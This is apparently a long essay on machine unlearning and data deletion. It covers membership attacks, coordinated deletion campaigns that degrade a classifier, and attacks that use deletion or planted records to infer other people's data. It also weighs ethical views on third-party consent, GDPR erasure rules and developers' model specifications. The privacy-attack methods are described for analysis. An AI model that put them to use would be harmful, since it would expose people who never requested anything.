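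Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a sample of the emails, deleted 1% of them with fast unlearning methods and ran a membership attack. They then repeated the experiment, changing only the area codes in the deleted emails to the rarest code. When the deleted emails had their original codes, the attack scored 16.7% higher on a model that used an unlearning method called SCRUB than on a retrained model. When they had the rare code, it scored 25.1% higher. Across several methods, datasets and attacks, rare records usually leaked at least 20% more than random ones.

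"Minority" here means any value that is rare in the data, whether or not it corresponds to a social group. Most of the difference existed before the deletion. In the model with nothing deleted, the corresponding figures were 19.0% and 28.3%. That model had learned the rare records more strongly, and SCRUB removed only a little of what the model had learned.

This risk affects people who ask for deletion, and full retraining would remove their records completely. But Carlini and colleagues found the onion effect, which affects people who don't ask, in models they had trained from scratch without the deleted images. A better deletion method would therefore help the requesters without necessarily protecting anyone else.

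### Requesters who react or coordinate

People can also decide whether to delete their data by watching what happens after others delete theirs. Cianfarani and Cohen call such requesters adaptive. In their example, Alice uses a chatbot that its provider updates after every deletion. At first it reveals nothing about her. A few weeks and several deletions later, it repeats her personal information, and she can still have her data removed. They contrast her with Bob, who had no chance to adapt because his personal information appeared only in the final model.

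Requesters are collective if they choose what to delete using knowledge of the whole training set, not just of their own data and the model. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance novelists who vote on whether they should all withdraw their books. Participants in an anonymous medical study, by contrast, would have to decide separately.

Deletion requests can do more damage when the requesters coordinate. Suppose a model memorizes the right answer for each of two kinds of record, and guesses for a kind once no examples of it remain. The data contains about 50 records of each kind, though the exact numbers vary, and the requesters can delete 50 in total. They damage the model only if they remove every record of one kind. Requesters who can see all the data pick the kind with fewer records and succeed if either kind has 50 or fewer, which happens about three-quarters of the time. Requesters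 who can't see the data have to guess which kind has fewer, and they succeed about half the time. Coordination therefore makes the expected damage about 1.5 times as large.

Cianfarani and Cohen also tested deletion requests on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. In each test, they deleted 9,000 pictures in batches of 1,000 and retrained the model after each batch. After random deletions, the classifier was 83.2% accurate. When they ranked the pictures once by estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the most valuable first, it was 81.6% accurate. When they recalculated the ranking after every batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

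Recalculating helped so much because a picture's value depends on which others remain. If two pictures teach the model the same thing, neither seems essential until the other is deleted. Requesters who could work out the most damaging set of 9,000 in advance would gain nothing by reacting to each update, but that calculation is far too large, so they watch how the model changes and choose their next requests accordingly.

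The drop to 62.7% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because those requesters were trying to damage the model and had access to all its data. Cianfarani and Cohen also simulated people who left for more ordinary reasons, either because the model classified their data confidently or because an attacker could easily detect them. These requesters did about as much damage as random ones, even when they reacted to earlier deletions. The experiment used one dataset and one type of model, and the provider did nothing to replace the lost data.

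The deletion method also affected accuracy, which fell only slightly or not at all when SCRUB was used instead of retraining. This smaller loss protects other users from a hostile campaign of deletion requests, but it may occur partly because the model keeps some of what it learned from the deleted pictures.

People who leave for privacy reasons could set off a chain reaction, in which each departure exposes someone else who then wants to leave. Carlini and colleagues simulated something close to this by removing the 100 most exposed images, measuring everyone's exposure again and repeating the process 50 times. The remaining images ended up about as exposed as they did after removing 5,000 at once. More than 80% of the removed images were the same under both methods, so reacting to each round didn't solve the problem or make it much worse.

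A requester can also use deletion to learn about other people. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a median. Suppose five employees earn 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000, and their company publishes the median, 50,000. The employee who earns 60,000 then withdraws her figure. With four salaries left, the company publishes the lower of the two middle ones, 40,000. She has learned the exact salary of a colleague who made no request, even though the company did what exact unlearning requires.

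A median reveals someone's salary even before a deletion, so this example alone doesn't prove that deletion is the problem. Cohen and colleagues also describe attacks on statistics that can be safe to publish once. In one, a system publishes the number of postcodes whose record count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker who has planted three records with a certain postcode deletes two of them. If one real person has that postcode, two records remain and the published number rises by one. If nobody does, one record remains and the number stays the same.

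Adding random noise to the count would hide the answer if the system published it only once. But an attacker who controls a great many records can keep deleting them and comparing the results, and enough noisy answers can reveal almost everyone's data. Cohen and colleagues prove that for another specially designed task, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct nearly the entire dataset, whatever method the provider uses to produce correct answers after each deletion.

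Another proposed standard for deletion would protect the people who stay. Someone who sees the original result and then requests deletions should learn nothing more about the remaining data than the original result and the deleted records already reveal. Publishing the total of the five salaries would meet this standard. When the employee withdraws, the total falls from 250,000 to 190,000, and the difference is only her own salary.

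## Whose consent matters

When the employee withdrew her salary from a published median, she revealed a colleague's salary, and nobody had asked the colleague. There are four main views on whether somebody should have asked. The first is that the requester's decision is enough. The second is that every affected third party should have a veto. The third is that the affected people should decide together, by voting or through representatives. The fourth is that nobody needs third parties' consent, but the provider must be able to justify the change to them.

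### What a requester can decide alone

A deletion request usually needs only the requester's consent. In the recommender example, Ben doesn't ask Cara before he deletes the film ratings that shaped her recommendations. That seems right, because the ratings describe what Ben watched and could embarrass him, not Cara. Protecting her from a bad recommendation is a poor reason to make him leave his ratings with a company.

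Some requests also affect people who did not make them. The analyst with the shared assistant was entitled to decide what "last year" meant in her own question, but not in her colleague's. Brian Hood could reasonably insist that ChatGPT stop calling him a criminal, but the filter on his name also blocked answers about other men called Brian Hood.

Even Ben's case assumes that the ratings concern only him. If data about one person also reveals something about others, it is less clear that one person's consent is enough to decide what happens to the data.

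### Why individual consent fits shared data badly

Target, an American retailer, studied the purchases of the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry. It found shopping habits that set these women apart, then used them to work out which other customers were probably pregnant, although those customers had not told Target. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to disclose something exposes everyone who resembles them.

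How much it exposes them depends on how closely their traits are related. Suppose a company wants to estimate two sisters' risk of a disease. The risks follow a normal distribution, each has a variance of 1 on some scale, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If one sister discloses her risk, the company's uncertainty about the other falls from 1 to

1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

If she withdraws the information and the company discards everything it learned from it, the uncertainty returns to 1. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) calls the reduction in uncertainty, here 0.64, "leaked information". The calculation assumes that the first sister discloses her exact risk, but in the paper's model, people's data also contain random noise. If the noise varied as much as the risk, the uncertainty would fall only to 0.68.

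The second sister's position changes when many people resemble her. The table assumes exact disclosure and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of people.

| Other people who have disclosed | Uncertainty about her | Uncertainty after one of them withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 0.220 | 0.222 |

Once ten people have disclosed, one of them withdrawing does almost nothing to protect her. Her own refusal also protects her less, because the company can already estimate most of what she is withholding. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that refusal in general protects people less as those who consent come closer to a representative sample.

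This also makes it hard to infer much from people's willingness to give up their data. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform values information about each of two users at 1. Suppose the first user values her privacy at only 0.5 and the second values hers at 5. The first user sells. If their data are almost perfectly correlated, her data also reveal nearly everything about the second user, who might as well sell for next to nothing. The platform gains 2 in total and the users lose 5.5, although both agreed to sell.

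Economists call an effect like this an externality, a harm or benefit to somebody outside the transaction. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) defines a data externality as the effect that other consumers' decisions to share their data have on a consumer. It can be positive, as when drivers' locations show others where traffic is heavy. In the paper's model, shared data help consumers find out how much they want a product, but also help the seller charge each of them as much as possible.

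The same disclosure can help one person and harm another. Suppose a very large number of consumers would all value a new product equally, but none of them yet knows how much. The data externality, which is the effect of other people's sharing on a consumer, is then ⅛ − G/2, where G is the share of a consumer's uncertainty that she can resolve with her own information. If G is 10%, she gains 0.075. If G is 50%, she loses 0.125, because she had less to learn from others and the seller still discovers what she will pay.

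Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that data law overlooks these effects because it mostly governs the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data, and largely ignores the "horizontal" relations among people whom the data link. In one of Viljoen's examples, a former gang member posts pictures of his tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. A company uses the pictures to build a recognition tool, and the police detain another man who has the same tattoo. The first man consented and approves of the use, so stronger rights over his data would not help the man in custody.

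### A veto for everyone affected

A veto would protect the detained man, and it works well for requests where the system can treat the person asking and the person affected differently. For example, if the assistant asks the analyst's colleague whether to apply her definition of "last year" to his question, he can refuse and she still gets the answer she wanted.

A recommender or credit model usually can't do that, because everyone depends on the same weights. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, altering a single interaction changed every user's recommendations. If Ben needed the consent of 1,000 other users, and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance of no objections would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so in practice he could never delete anything.

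The provider would also struggle to identify the people with a veto. A bank can't tell which applicants a deletion would affect until it has retrained its model. A veto protects whatever the system does now, including its mistakes. An applicant the model had wrongly accepted could use a veto to block the correction, but a veto wouldn't let a wrongly rejected applicant force the bank to make one.

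### A vote for everyone affected

If no single third party should be able to stop a change, perhaps all of them together should have a say. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments, but many of its defenders now extend it to companies.

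*Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) restates the view, defended in Goodin's influential 2007 article, that everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda should have a vote. There is a good reason to include so many people. Suppose a provider has to choose a filter to stop false claims about Anna Berg, the dentist with 39 namesakes. A filter on her name would affect all of them, while a perfect filter on the fraud claim would affect only the accountant who really has a conviction. If only the people affected by the chosen filter may vote, nobody can list the voters until the decision is made. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any of the options might affect.

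The agenda could include almost anything, so he concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. He argues that including unaffected people does no harm, because people who vote purely on their interests will vote at random when they have none at stake. That assumption seems doubtful for AI, since few people would vote at random on how Grok should answer questions about political violence, even if they never used it.

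Equal votes also give too little weight to the people with most at stake. Suppose Ben's interest in deleting his data is worth 10, and each of 1,000 other users would lose 0.02. In an ordinary vote, he loses by 1,000 to 1. Fung and Gray discuss weighting votes by what each person stands to gain or lose. Ben would then lose by only 20 to 10, but he would still lose, because enough trivial interests can outweigh a serious one.

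Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses another scheme, which Goodin proposed with Ana Tanasoca. Everyone gets the same total voting power and can distribute it over different decisions as they like. If each user of a chatbot had 100 votes a year, the 39 namesakes could cast all 3,900 of theirs on the choice of filter and defeat 3,000 users who each cast one vote for a cheaper option. This would protect small groups with a strong interest in one decision, though a namesake who didn't use the chatbot would have no votes unless the provider gave her some.

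Some of the people affected can't vote. A deletion may change the decision on someone who will apply for a loan in three years but doesn't yet know she will. Goodin suggests guardians for people who can't represent themselves, as parents do for children. He thinks this works poorly for people in the distant future, because nobody knows them or feels close to them. He thinks fixed duties that a majority can't override would protect them better. A lender's future customers are less remote, but no guardian could know which of them a particular deletion would harm. A rule against relying on fragile predictions would protect them without anyone having to identify who would be harmed.

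For Fung and Gray, people can have a say by voting, by speaking at a public meeting, through a union, or through a legal duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect others. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this broad idea to AI, arguing that every individual and community affected by an AI system is entitled to shape, criticize and govern it.

### When a decision belongs to somebody else

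The best-known objection to giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, along with anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. It is her life, and they have no right to a say. Nozick adds that the musicians in the conductor Arturo Toscanini's orchestra had no right to a say in whether he retired, even though his retirement would have cost them a good living.

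People who withdraw their own data have a strong reply to others affected by the withdrawal. The 39-year-old man whose census record changed 603 other predictions may have affected the prospects of the people those predictions were about, but that doesn't give them authority over his record. When a decision affects people, that is a reason to consider their interests, but it takes a further argument to show that the decision is partly theirs.

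It is much less clear that the reply covers how the provider chooses to carry out a request. The woman is deciding about her own marriage, but when OpenAI chooses between filtering Hood's name and filtering the false claim, it is mostly deciding how to treat other people. Hood's right not to be defamed gives him no special authority over which filter OpenAI uses, as long as the filter works.

Nozick could answer that the provider owns the system. He argues that if someone founds a private town on fairly acquired land, people who choose to move there get no say in running it unless the founder grants them one. xAI could similarly tell Grok's users that it owns the chatbot and that they are free to leave.

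But unlike people who move to the town, many third parties never chose to use the system. A man called Brian Hood who has never opened ChatGPT can't escape its filter by leaving, because the filter still applies when a friend tries to use ChatGPT to write his wedding speech. A provider must also keep its promises, even though it owns the system. A company that sells an assistant to a hospital owes the staff answers to their own questions, whatever it agreed with one analyst. And Nozick himself notes that someone with the right to make a decision may still have to consider how it affects others. Even if his argument shows that third parties have no vote on the provider's method, it doesn't show that the provider may ignore them.

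### Adding data and withdrawing it

In the example of the two sisters, disclosure and withdrawal change the uncertainty about the second sister by the same amount, but they differ morally. Disclosure newly exposes her, while withdrawal only puts her back where she would have been if her sister had kept quiet. If she wants privacy, she can complain about the disclosure but not about the withdrawal.

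She might see it differently if the disclosure had helped her, for example by showing her doctor that she needed an early test. The withdrawal would then take away something she had come to rely on. The question is whether anyone can have a claim to the continued use of another person's data.

Nozick gives an example that can be used against such a claim. Someone lends a bus to a group of people for a year. They organize their lives around it and keep it in good repair, and when the owner returns, they demand a say in what happens to it. Depending on the bus doesn't make it theirs. They benefited from having it, and they would have agreed to give it back if the question had come up earlier. Cara likewise got better recommendations while Ben's ratings were in the system, but by the same reasoning she has no right to keep his ratings there.

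The strongest case on the other side comes from medical data. Suppose a hospital uses the records of five patients to estimate the right dose of a drug for people with a rare genetic variant. If one patient withdraws, the variance of the estimate rises by 25%, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of cases. The next patient with the variant may get a worse dose. With 500 patients, one withdrawal would raise the variance by only 0.2%.

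The bus is also a poor comparison in one respect. Only one party can use a bus at a time, so the owner needs it back to drive it. A patient can use her own medical history whether or not the hospital keeps a copy, so her withdrawal can do other patients a lot of harm without giving her anything she lacked. She may also have benefited from records that earlier patients left in place, which gives her some reason to leave hers for others.

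These are good reasons for her to stay, but they don't show that other patients have a right to make her stay. Withdrawing protects her privacy, and people with rare conditions are the easiest to recognize in a dataset. If other patients had a stronger claim to keep using rarer records, the people most at risk from exposure would have the least freedom to withdraw. Some would probably refuse to take part at all, which would harm later patients more than an occasional withdrawal.

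The patient who needs the right dose has a claim to good care, but that claim is on the hospital. The hospital could recruit more volunteers, obtain comparable results from elsewhere, or have doctors monitor patients with the variant more closely. A research project could also tell participants when they join that it will keep the results of completed analyses. Those who joined on that condition could not fairly complain when the project kept to it, and other patients would lose less when someone left.

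Viljoen describes a city threatened by drought that wants to record every household's water use to share water fairly. Some residents object that the records would reveal their daily habits. But if too few households supply data, the plan will be unreliable, and the poorest and driest districts will suffer most. Viljoen thinks compulsory collection may be legitimate here if residents have a real say in its purposes and conditions. A private company collecting the same data for its own purposes, with no public control, would not have this justification.

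This argument is persuasive, but it supports a public rule that applies to everyone, not a right for one resident to stop another from withdrawing. It also depends on how serious the need is. A fair supply of water might justify compulsory data collection, but better film recommendations wouldn't.

### Unions, guilds and data trusts

It may make sense for people to decide as a group, since one person often achieves little by refusing but can expose many others by consenting. The guild of novelists in the previous section is one example. A union could negotiate with an employer over a shared assistant, including which definitions apply to all staff and whether managers can read what it stores. In a data trust, people hand control of their data to trustees, who must manage it for the members' benefit.

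A group can do some things that its members can't do separately. The two users in the example from Acemoglu and colleagues sold their data cheaply because each sale made the other user's privacy less worth protecting. Trustees acting for both could refuse to sell either set of data, and the platform would learn nothing. Competition between platforms, by contrast, doesn't correct the low prices and may even make users and platforms worse off overall, Acemoglu and colleagues find.

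They propose that an intermediary could instead change the data before passing them on, so that one person's data no longer reveal anything about others. In a simple version for the two sisters, the intermediary would subtract 0.8 times the second sister's risk from the first sister's risk. The result is uncorrelated with the second sister's risk, so it reveals nothing about her.

The intermediary needs the second sister's data to protect her, and the altered figure explains only 36% of the variation in the first sister's own risk. The method also removes helpful inferences along with harmful ones, so a hospital that used it on its records would stop one patient's data from exposing similar patients, but also from improving their treatment.

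A group needs rules about when it can bind its own members. If 60% of the novelists vote to withdraw their books, the guild can coordinate those withdrawals, but it should not withdraw the other 40%'s books unless those novelists agreed beforehand to accept the result. Otherwise the vote would replace their consent with the majority's. For decisions that are hard to reverse or that would burden a minority, the guild could require more than a simple majority, as Goodin also recommends for major political decisions. Trustees can act faster than members can vote, but members then depend on the trustees' judgment and need a way to replace them.

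The more difficult problem is that these groups usually represent the people who supply data, whom Viljoen distinguishes from the people a company uses the data on. The two populations may overlap very little. A trust for a bank's past borrowers could decide in good faith to withdraw their records, and this would harm applicants who have never borrowed from the bank. A staff union would represent the analyst and her colleague, but not the patients whose records they count, and perhaps not contractors who use the same assistant. The guild would not represent the model's users or novelists who hadn't joined, whose books would make up more of the training data if members withdrew theirs.

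Groups like these could therefore worsen spillovers, because they make it easier for many similar people to withdraw at once. When Orsingher and colleagues removed half of the right-wing men from the training data in their experiment, the resulting bias concerned other men. A trust for the men who withdrew would have had no duty to those other men.

Involving people outside the group would help. A hospital's committee on its shared assistant could include patients, and a lender could consult organizations that represent people with little credit history. But the representatives would need some power over the outcome.

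### A change that others could accept

The remaining view lets the provider make a change without third parties' consent if it can justify the change to each of them. This resembles philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The provider judges a change by the reasons people could give for objecting, not by whether they actually object. Ben's deletion therefore doesn't depend on whether 1,000 strangers happen to agree to it, and their trivial losses can't be added together to outweigh his claim.

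This test gives plausible answers in cases that the other tests handle poorly. Cara can't reasonably reject a principle that lets people delete what they watched, since it protects her too. A namesake of Hood's could reasonably reject a block on the whole name if a narrower filter would have protected Hood just as well. If no narrower filter worked, the namesake's objection would be weaker, but it would still be a reason to lift the block once a working filter became available. Under this test, the 51-year-old woman in the credit example can also object to her bank's reliance on a fragile prediction, but not to the stranger's withdrawal.

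The test is less decisive when people disagree about what is reasonable. Musk might say that Grok's users can't reasonably object to a chatbot that is more skeptical of the media, and many of them would disagree. The instructions determine what the chatbot tells everyone, so there is no private decision like Ben's to protect. A vote or a representative panel is most useful in cases like this. A panel could get the politics wrong too, but no one side would have chosen all its members.

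Another weakness is that the provider judges its own case. A company that wants a cheap filter has an interest in finding it justified. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* looks at how people outside an AI company could challenge its decisions. They would include anyone its products affect, customer or not. This power is weaker than a veto because the company can go ahead if its reasons hold up, but it has to give those reasons to someone who wants to find fault with them.

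For example, one of the 39 people who share the dentist's name could ask the provider to show that a narrower filter had failed. If the provider had never tried one, she would have a good case for making it try. But she would first have to find out that the error message on her CV came from a filter, and that the filter was there because of another Anna Berg.

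## How to weigh the request against its effects on others

Before a provider can justify a change to the people affected, it has to know what they lose, and a loss is always relative to some baseline. The baseline could be the treatment they received just before the request, the treatment they would receive if the system had never used the requester's data, or the treatment the provider owes them in any case.

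### Worse off than what?

In the earlier example, a model learned from 100 older people, 50 of them wealthy, and was retrained after 25 of the wealthy ones deleted their data. Suppose a lender offers cheaper loans to applicants the retrained model rates as likely to be wealthy. Ruth, an older applicant who was never in the data, now gets a lower estimate, even though half of all older people are wealthy.

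| Baseline | Ruth's estimate under it | Her estimate now | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system just before the requests | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| The system if it had never used the 25 records | 33% | 33% | None |
| An estimate that matches the facts about older people | 50% | 33% | 17 points |

The last row depends on what share of older people are actually wealthy. If only a third were, the original data would have overstated their wealth, and Ruth would have lost 17 points that she wasn't entitled to.

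The never-used baseline is the fairest way to judge the 25 people who left. They put Ruth where she would have been if they had never shared their data, and she could not have demanded that they share it. But this baseline is too lenient a standard for the lender, because any correctly retrained model would meet it, however biased. The lender chose to decide loans with a model trained on data from so few older people, so it should be responsible for whether her estimate is defensible.

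The system as it was just before the request is the easiest baseline to measure, but it matters morally mainly when someone has relied on it. The applicant who spent a year raising her income to $50,000 on her lender's advice has a complaint that Ruth doesn't have.

Some people would say a lender owes it to its applicants to ignore age altogether. After the deletions, 75 of the 175 remaining people are wealthy, so a model that ignored age would give Ruth 43%. She would still lose seven points, but so would a younger applicant.

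Whichever baseline the lender uses, it has to measure the combined effect of the requests. The first deletion lowers the share of older people who are wealthy from 50% to 49.5%, and the 25th lowers it from 34.2% to 33.3%. None of the 25 requests moves Ruth's estimate by as much as one point, so a lender that checked them one by one would miss the 17-point drop. It would also be odd to blame the last person more than the first just for asking later.

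Orsingher and colleagues combine two of these baselines when they score deletion methods. They compare the information a model retains about the deleted people with what a retrained model contains, but they measure the model's bias against zero rather than against the retrained model's bias. This seems right, because a requester can ask to be treated as if their data had never been used, while other people can ask for fair treatment even if perfect deletion would make the model unfair.

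Sometimes the choice of baseline doesn't matter. For example, the analyst's colleague should have got a patient count of 0 under all three baselines, but the assistant told him 2.

### What gives a request or an objection weight

The first consideration is the strength of the requester's claim, which depends on whether she is exercising a right, correcting an error or expressing a taste. Someone with a right to deletion doesn't have to show that deletion is best for everyone. A correction has the advantage that other users usually want the truth too. A taste, such as a preference for rounded numbers, is the weakest reason to change anything for other people, especially since the provider can usually satisfy it in the requester's own sessions. Even a strong claim to a result may not entitle the requester to a particular method, as Hood's case showed.

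The severity of a third party's loss depends on what happens to them, not on how much the system's output changes. If a lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, an applicant whose score drops from 50.5 to 49.5 is refused a loan, while one whose score drops from 90 to 70 is still approved. For the same reason, a small change in a face-match score can do more harm than a completely new list of film recommendations.

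It also matters whether the system already served the affected people badly. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% for one group and from 60% to 55% for another. Further losses in the second group deserve extra weight, even though a provider that looked at relative changes would worry more about the first, whose errors doubled while the second's rose by only an eighth. People in the second group were already bearing most of the system's failures, now get a wrong answer almost half the time, and probably have fewer records to make up for the missing ones. Having few similar records can also strengthen the request, since people with rare records are often the easiest to expose.

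One reason to prefer a filter over a change to the weights is that the provider can switch a filter off in a minute. If the request is to delete data, though, keeping the old model as a backup also keeps what it learned from that data. Restoring a system also doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. Some effects can be corrected later, such as a refused loan, but others can't, such as a night in a police cell.

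### One serious loss against many small ones

The number of people affected is harder to weigh. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues against adding up small losses. He imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his and no one experiences the viewers' combined disappointment. Numbers can still matter when the losses on both sides are similarly serious.

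Alastair Norcross replied to views of this kind in *Comparing Harms* (1997) with the example of speed limits. Most people accept limits that cause some deaths lower limits would prevent, and the main benefit is convenience for a very large number of drivers. If that is reasonable, many small benefits can outweigh a few very large losses.

The previous section valued Ben's interest in deleting his film ratings at 10 and the loss to each of the 1,000 other users at 0.02. Comparing Ben with any one of them favors approving his request, but adding up their losses favors refusing it, because they total 20. Now suppose all 1,001 users make the same request. Each gains 10 from their own deletion and loses 20 from other people's, so approving every request leaves everyone 10 worse off.

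Scanlon has an answer, because his test applies to general principles, not single decisions. Any user can object to a principle under which she loses 20 and gains 10. The two views still disagree when requests are less common. If 100 of the 1,001 users delete their data, each of them gains about 8 overall and each of the others loses 2. Comparing individuals favors allowing the deletions, but adding up the effects favors refusing them, because the losses total about 1,800 and the gains about 800.

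For deletion, the individual comparison seems more convincing. Anyone may one day need to delete something, and the 0.02 may not be a real loss, since the new recommendations are on average about as good as the old ones. Adding up the losses is a stronger objection to a request based on taste, where a slight convenience for one user would mean a slightly worse default for thousands of others.

A provider should also not treat a small chance of a serious loss as a small loss. If a deletion gives each of 10,000 loan applicants a 1% chance of being wrongly refused, about 100 people will lose a loan, and their complaints are serious even on Scanlon's view.

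### What the law settles

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased if, for example, a company no longer needs it, relied on consent that they have withdrawn, or processed it unlawfully. The article makes exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, and legal claims. It also makes one for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics if erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it.

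The research exception could matter for the hospital that estimates a drug dose from only five patients' records. With 500 patients, the effect of one withdrawal would be hard to call serious.

None of the exceptions to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR mentions people whom a model treats differently after a deletion. Under Articles 15(4) and 20(4), by contrast, a person's right to get a copy of their data or move it to another service must not adversely affect other people's rights and freedoms. A copy of a group conversation, for instance, could contain someone else's private messages. Article 17 has no such clause, perhaps because erasure doesn't give the requester anyone else's data.

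Third parties' interests could still matter when a company trains a model on the basis of a "legitimate interest" rather than consent. Someone who objects under Article 21 can have their data erased unless the company shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A lender might argue that removing the objector's record would harm other borrowers, but it would have to show real harm to them, not just the cost of retraining. If the lender relied on consent and the borrower withdraws it, the rules don't obviously allow for this argument unless another legal basis applies.

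In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Irish regulator had asked, among other things, what should happen to a model that its developer trained on unlawfully processed data. In that situation, people can request erasure, and a regulator can also order it without a request (Velli, 2024). Regulators may also order retraining, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

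Regulators may order the developer to delete the whole model, depending on whether deletion is proportionate and whether the model could be retrained instead. According to Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, the factors include the risks to the people whose data the developer used, how serious the violation is, the volume of data, and technical and financial feasibility. The list is open-ended, so a regulator could also consider patients who depend on the model, but the opinion gives no method for weighing harm to them against erasing one person's data.

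Under the opinion, a past violation should also not make a model's later use unlawful if the developer has truly anonymized the model and that use involves no personal data, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes. Deleting a person's data could then leave such a model's existing weights unchanged and affect other people only when the provider next trained on the reduced data.

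Recent changes to the GDPR have not filled the gap. A regulation the EU adopted in 2025 covers how national authorities handle cross-border complaints and does not address the grounds for erasure. Under more substantial amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, a developer that finds sensitive data in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from others. This would permit something like a filter instead of unlearning, but the exception depends on the developer's effort rather than on harm to third parties. The amendments would also give people an unconditional right to object to AI training that relies on legitimate interest, which would leave little room for the lender's argument about other borrowers.

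Third parties have their own rights, whether or not anyone has requested a change. Ruth could rely on discrimination law, or on Article 22, which often lets people demand human review of an important decision made entirely by a machine. These laws protect her against a bad decision by the lender but give her no power over the deletion.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about whose instructions their models should follow. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the company's fixed "root" rules first, then its adjustable system rules, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank below these, and context alone can override them. Text that the model reads, such as a web page or a quoted email, has no authority unless OpenAI, a developer or a user grants it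 some.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority essentially unchanged from the previous version. Third parties still can't give the model orders, but their interests count in other ways. One of the document's five values is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version also describes preventing the exposure of private information as a main purpose of the root rules. But it moves the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although it may make little practical difference.

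The new rules on memory are the most relevant to the problem of shared assistants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Before using a memory, the model should consider whether it is out of date, open to misreading or meant for a different audience. In one example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

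A shared assistant that followed these rules would probably not have turned the analyst's remark about "last year" into a standing definition. The document also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. That is a sensible baseline for a user's own preferences, and a provider could extend it to answers shaped by someone else's preferences.

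Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh, which The Decoder lists as Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Operators generally get more trust than users, but the order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should also care about the interests of other people in a conversation, though it treats their instructions as information, not orders. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible possible harms are, how many people they would affect, how vulnerable those people are and whether they consented, a list that includes most of the factors discussed above.

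Neither document seems to include a rule for deciding when one user's request may permanently change the service for others. Under the constitution, Claude should write its memories clearly and make any approvals in them easy to verify, which might help a colleague find out who agreed to a convention. But both documents mainly guide what a model does during a task. When a company adds a name to a blocklist, trains on ratings or removes a record, people make that decision outside the conversation. *Our approach to the Model Spec* stresses that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. That makes sense for a chatbot, but it leaves the company to weigh the effects on other users.

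### Which remedy to try first

A provider that expects a request to affect others should first try to narrow the change. If a narrower change can give the requester everything they are entitled to without affecting anyone else, no one has to be made worse off. For example, the provider can store a preference in one user's profile, or supply a corrected fact only for questions about the requester.

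If other people will still be affected by the change, the provider should honor the request and repair the effects on them. It could give more weight to the remaining records, collect new ones, or have a person review the decisions that changed. Most of this burden falls on the provider, which is fair, because it chose to serve everyone with the same system and profits from doing so.

Delaying the change comes next, because the requester has to wait. Batching requests lets a provider see a skew that no single request would reveal and repair it in one retraining. Batching can also protect privacy, because it is harder to work out a colleague's salary from a published median when several employees withdraw their data at once.

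Batching also makes deletion guarantees easier to keep. Cianfarani and Cohen cite a proof that SISA, a method that retrains only the part of a model affected by a deletion, can lose its guarantee when people choose their requests after seeing earlier updates. This problem doesn't arise if everyone submits their requests before the first update.

The drawback is that people in Bob's position can't object if a batch of other people's deletions exposes them. A provider that processes requests in batches should therefore let people check the updated model and make further requests before it publishes the weights. This may take several rounds, since each batch could expose somebody else. But the GDPR requires a company to act without undue delay and normally to tell the requester within a month what it has done, though it can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous.

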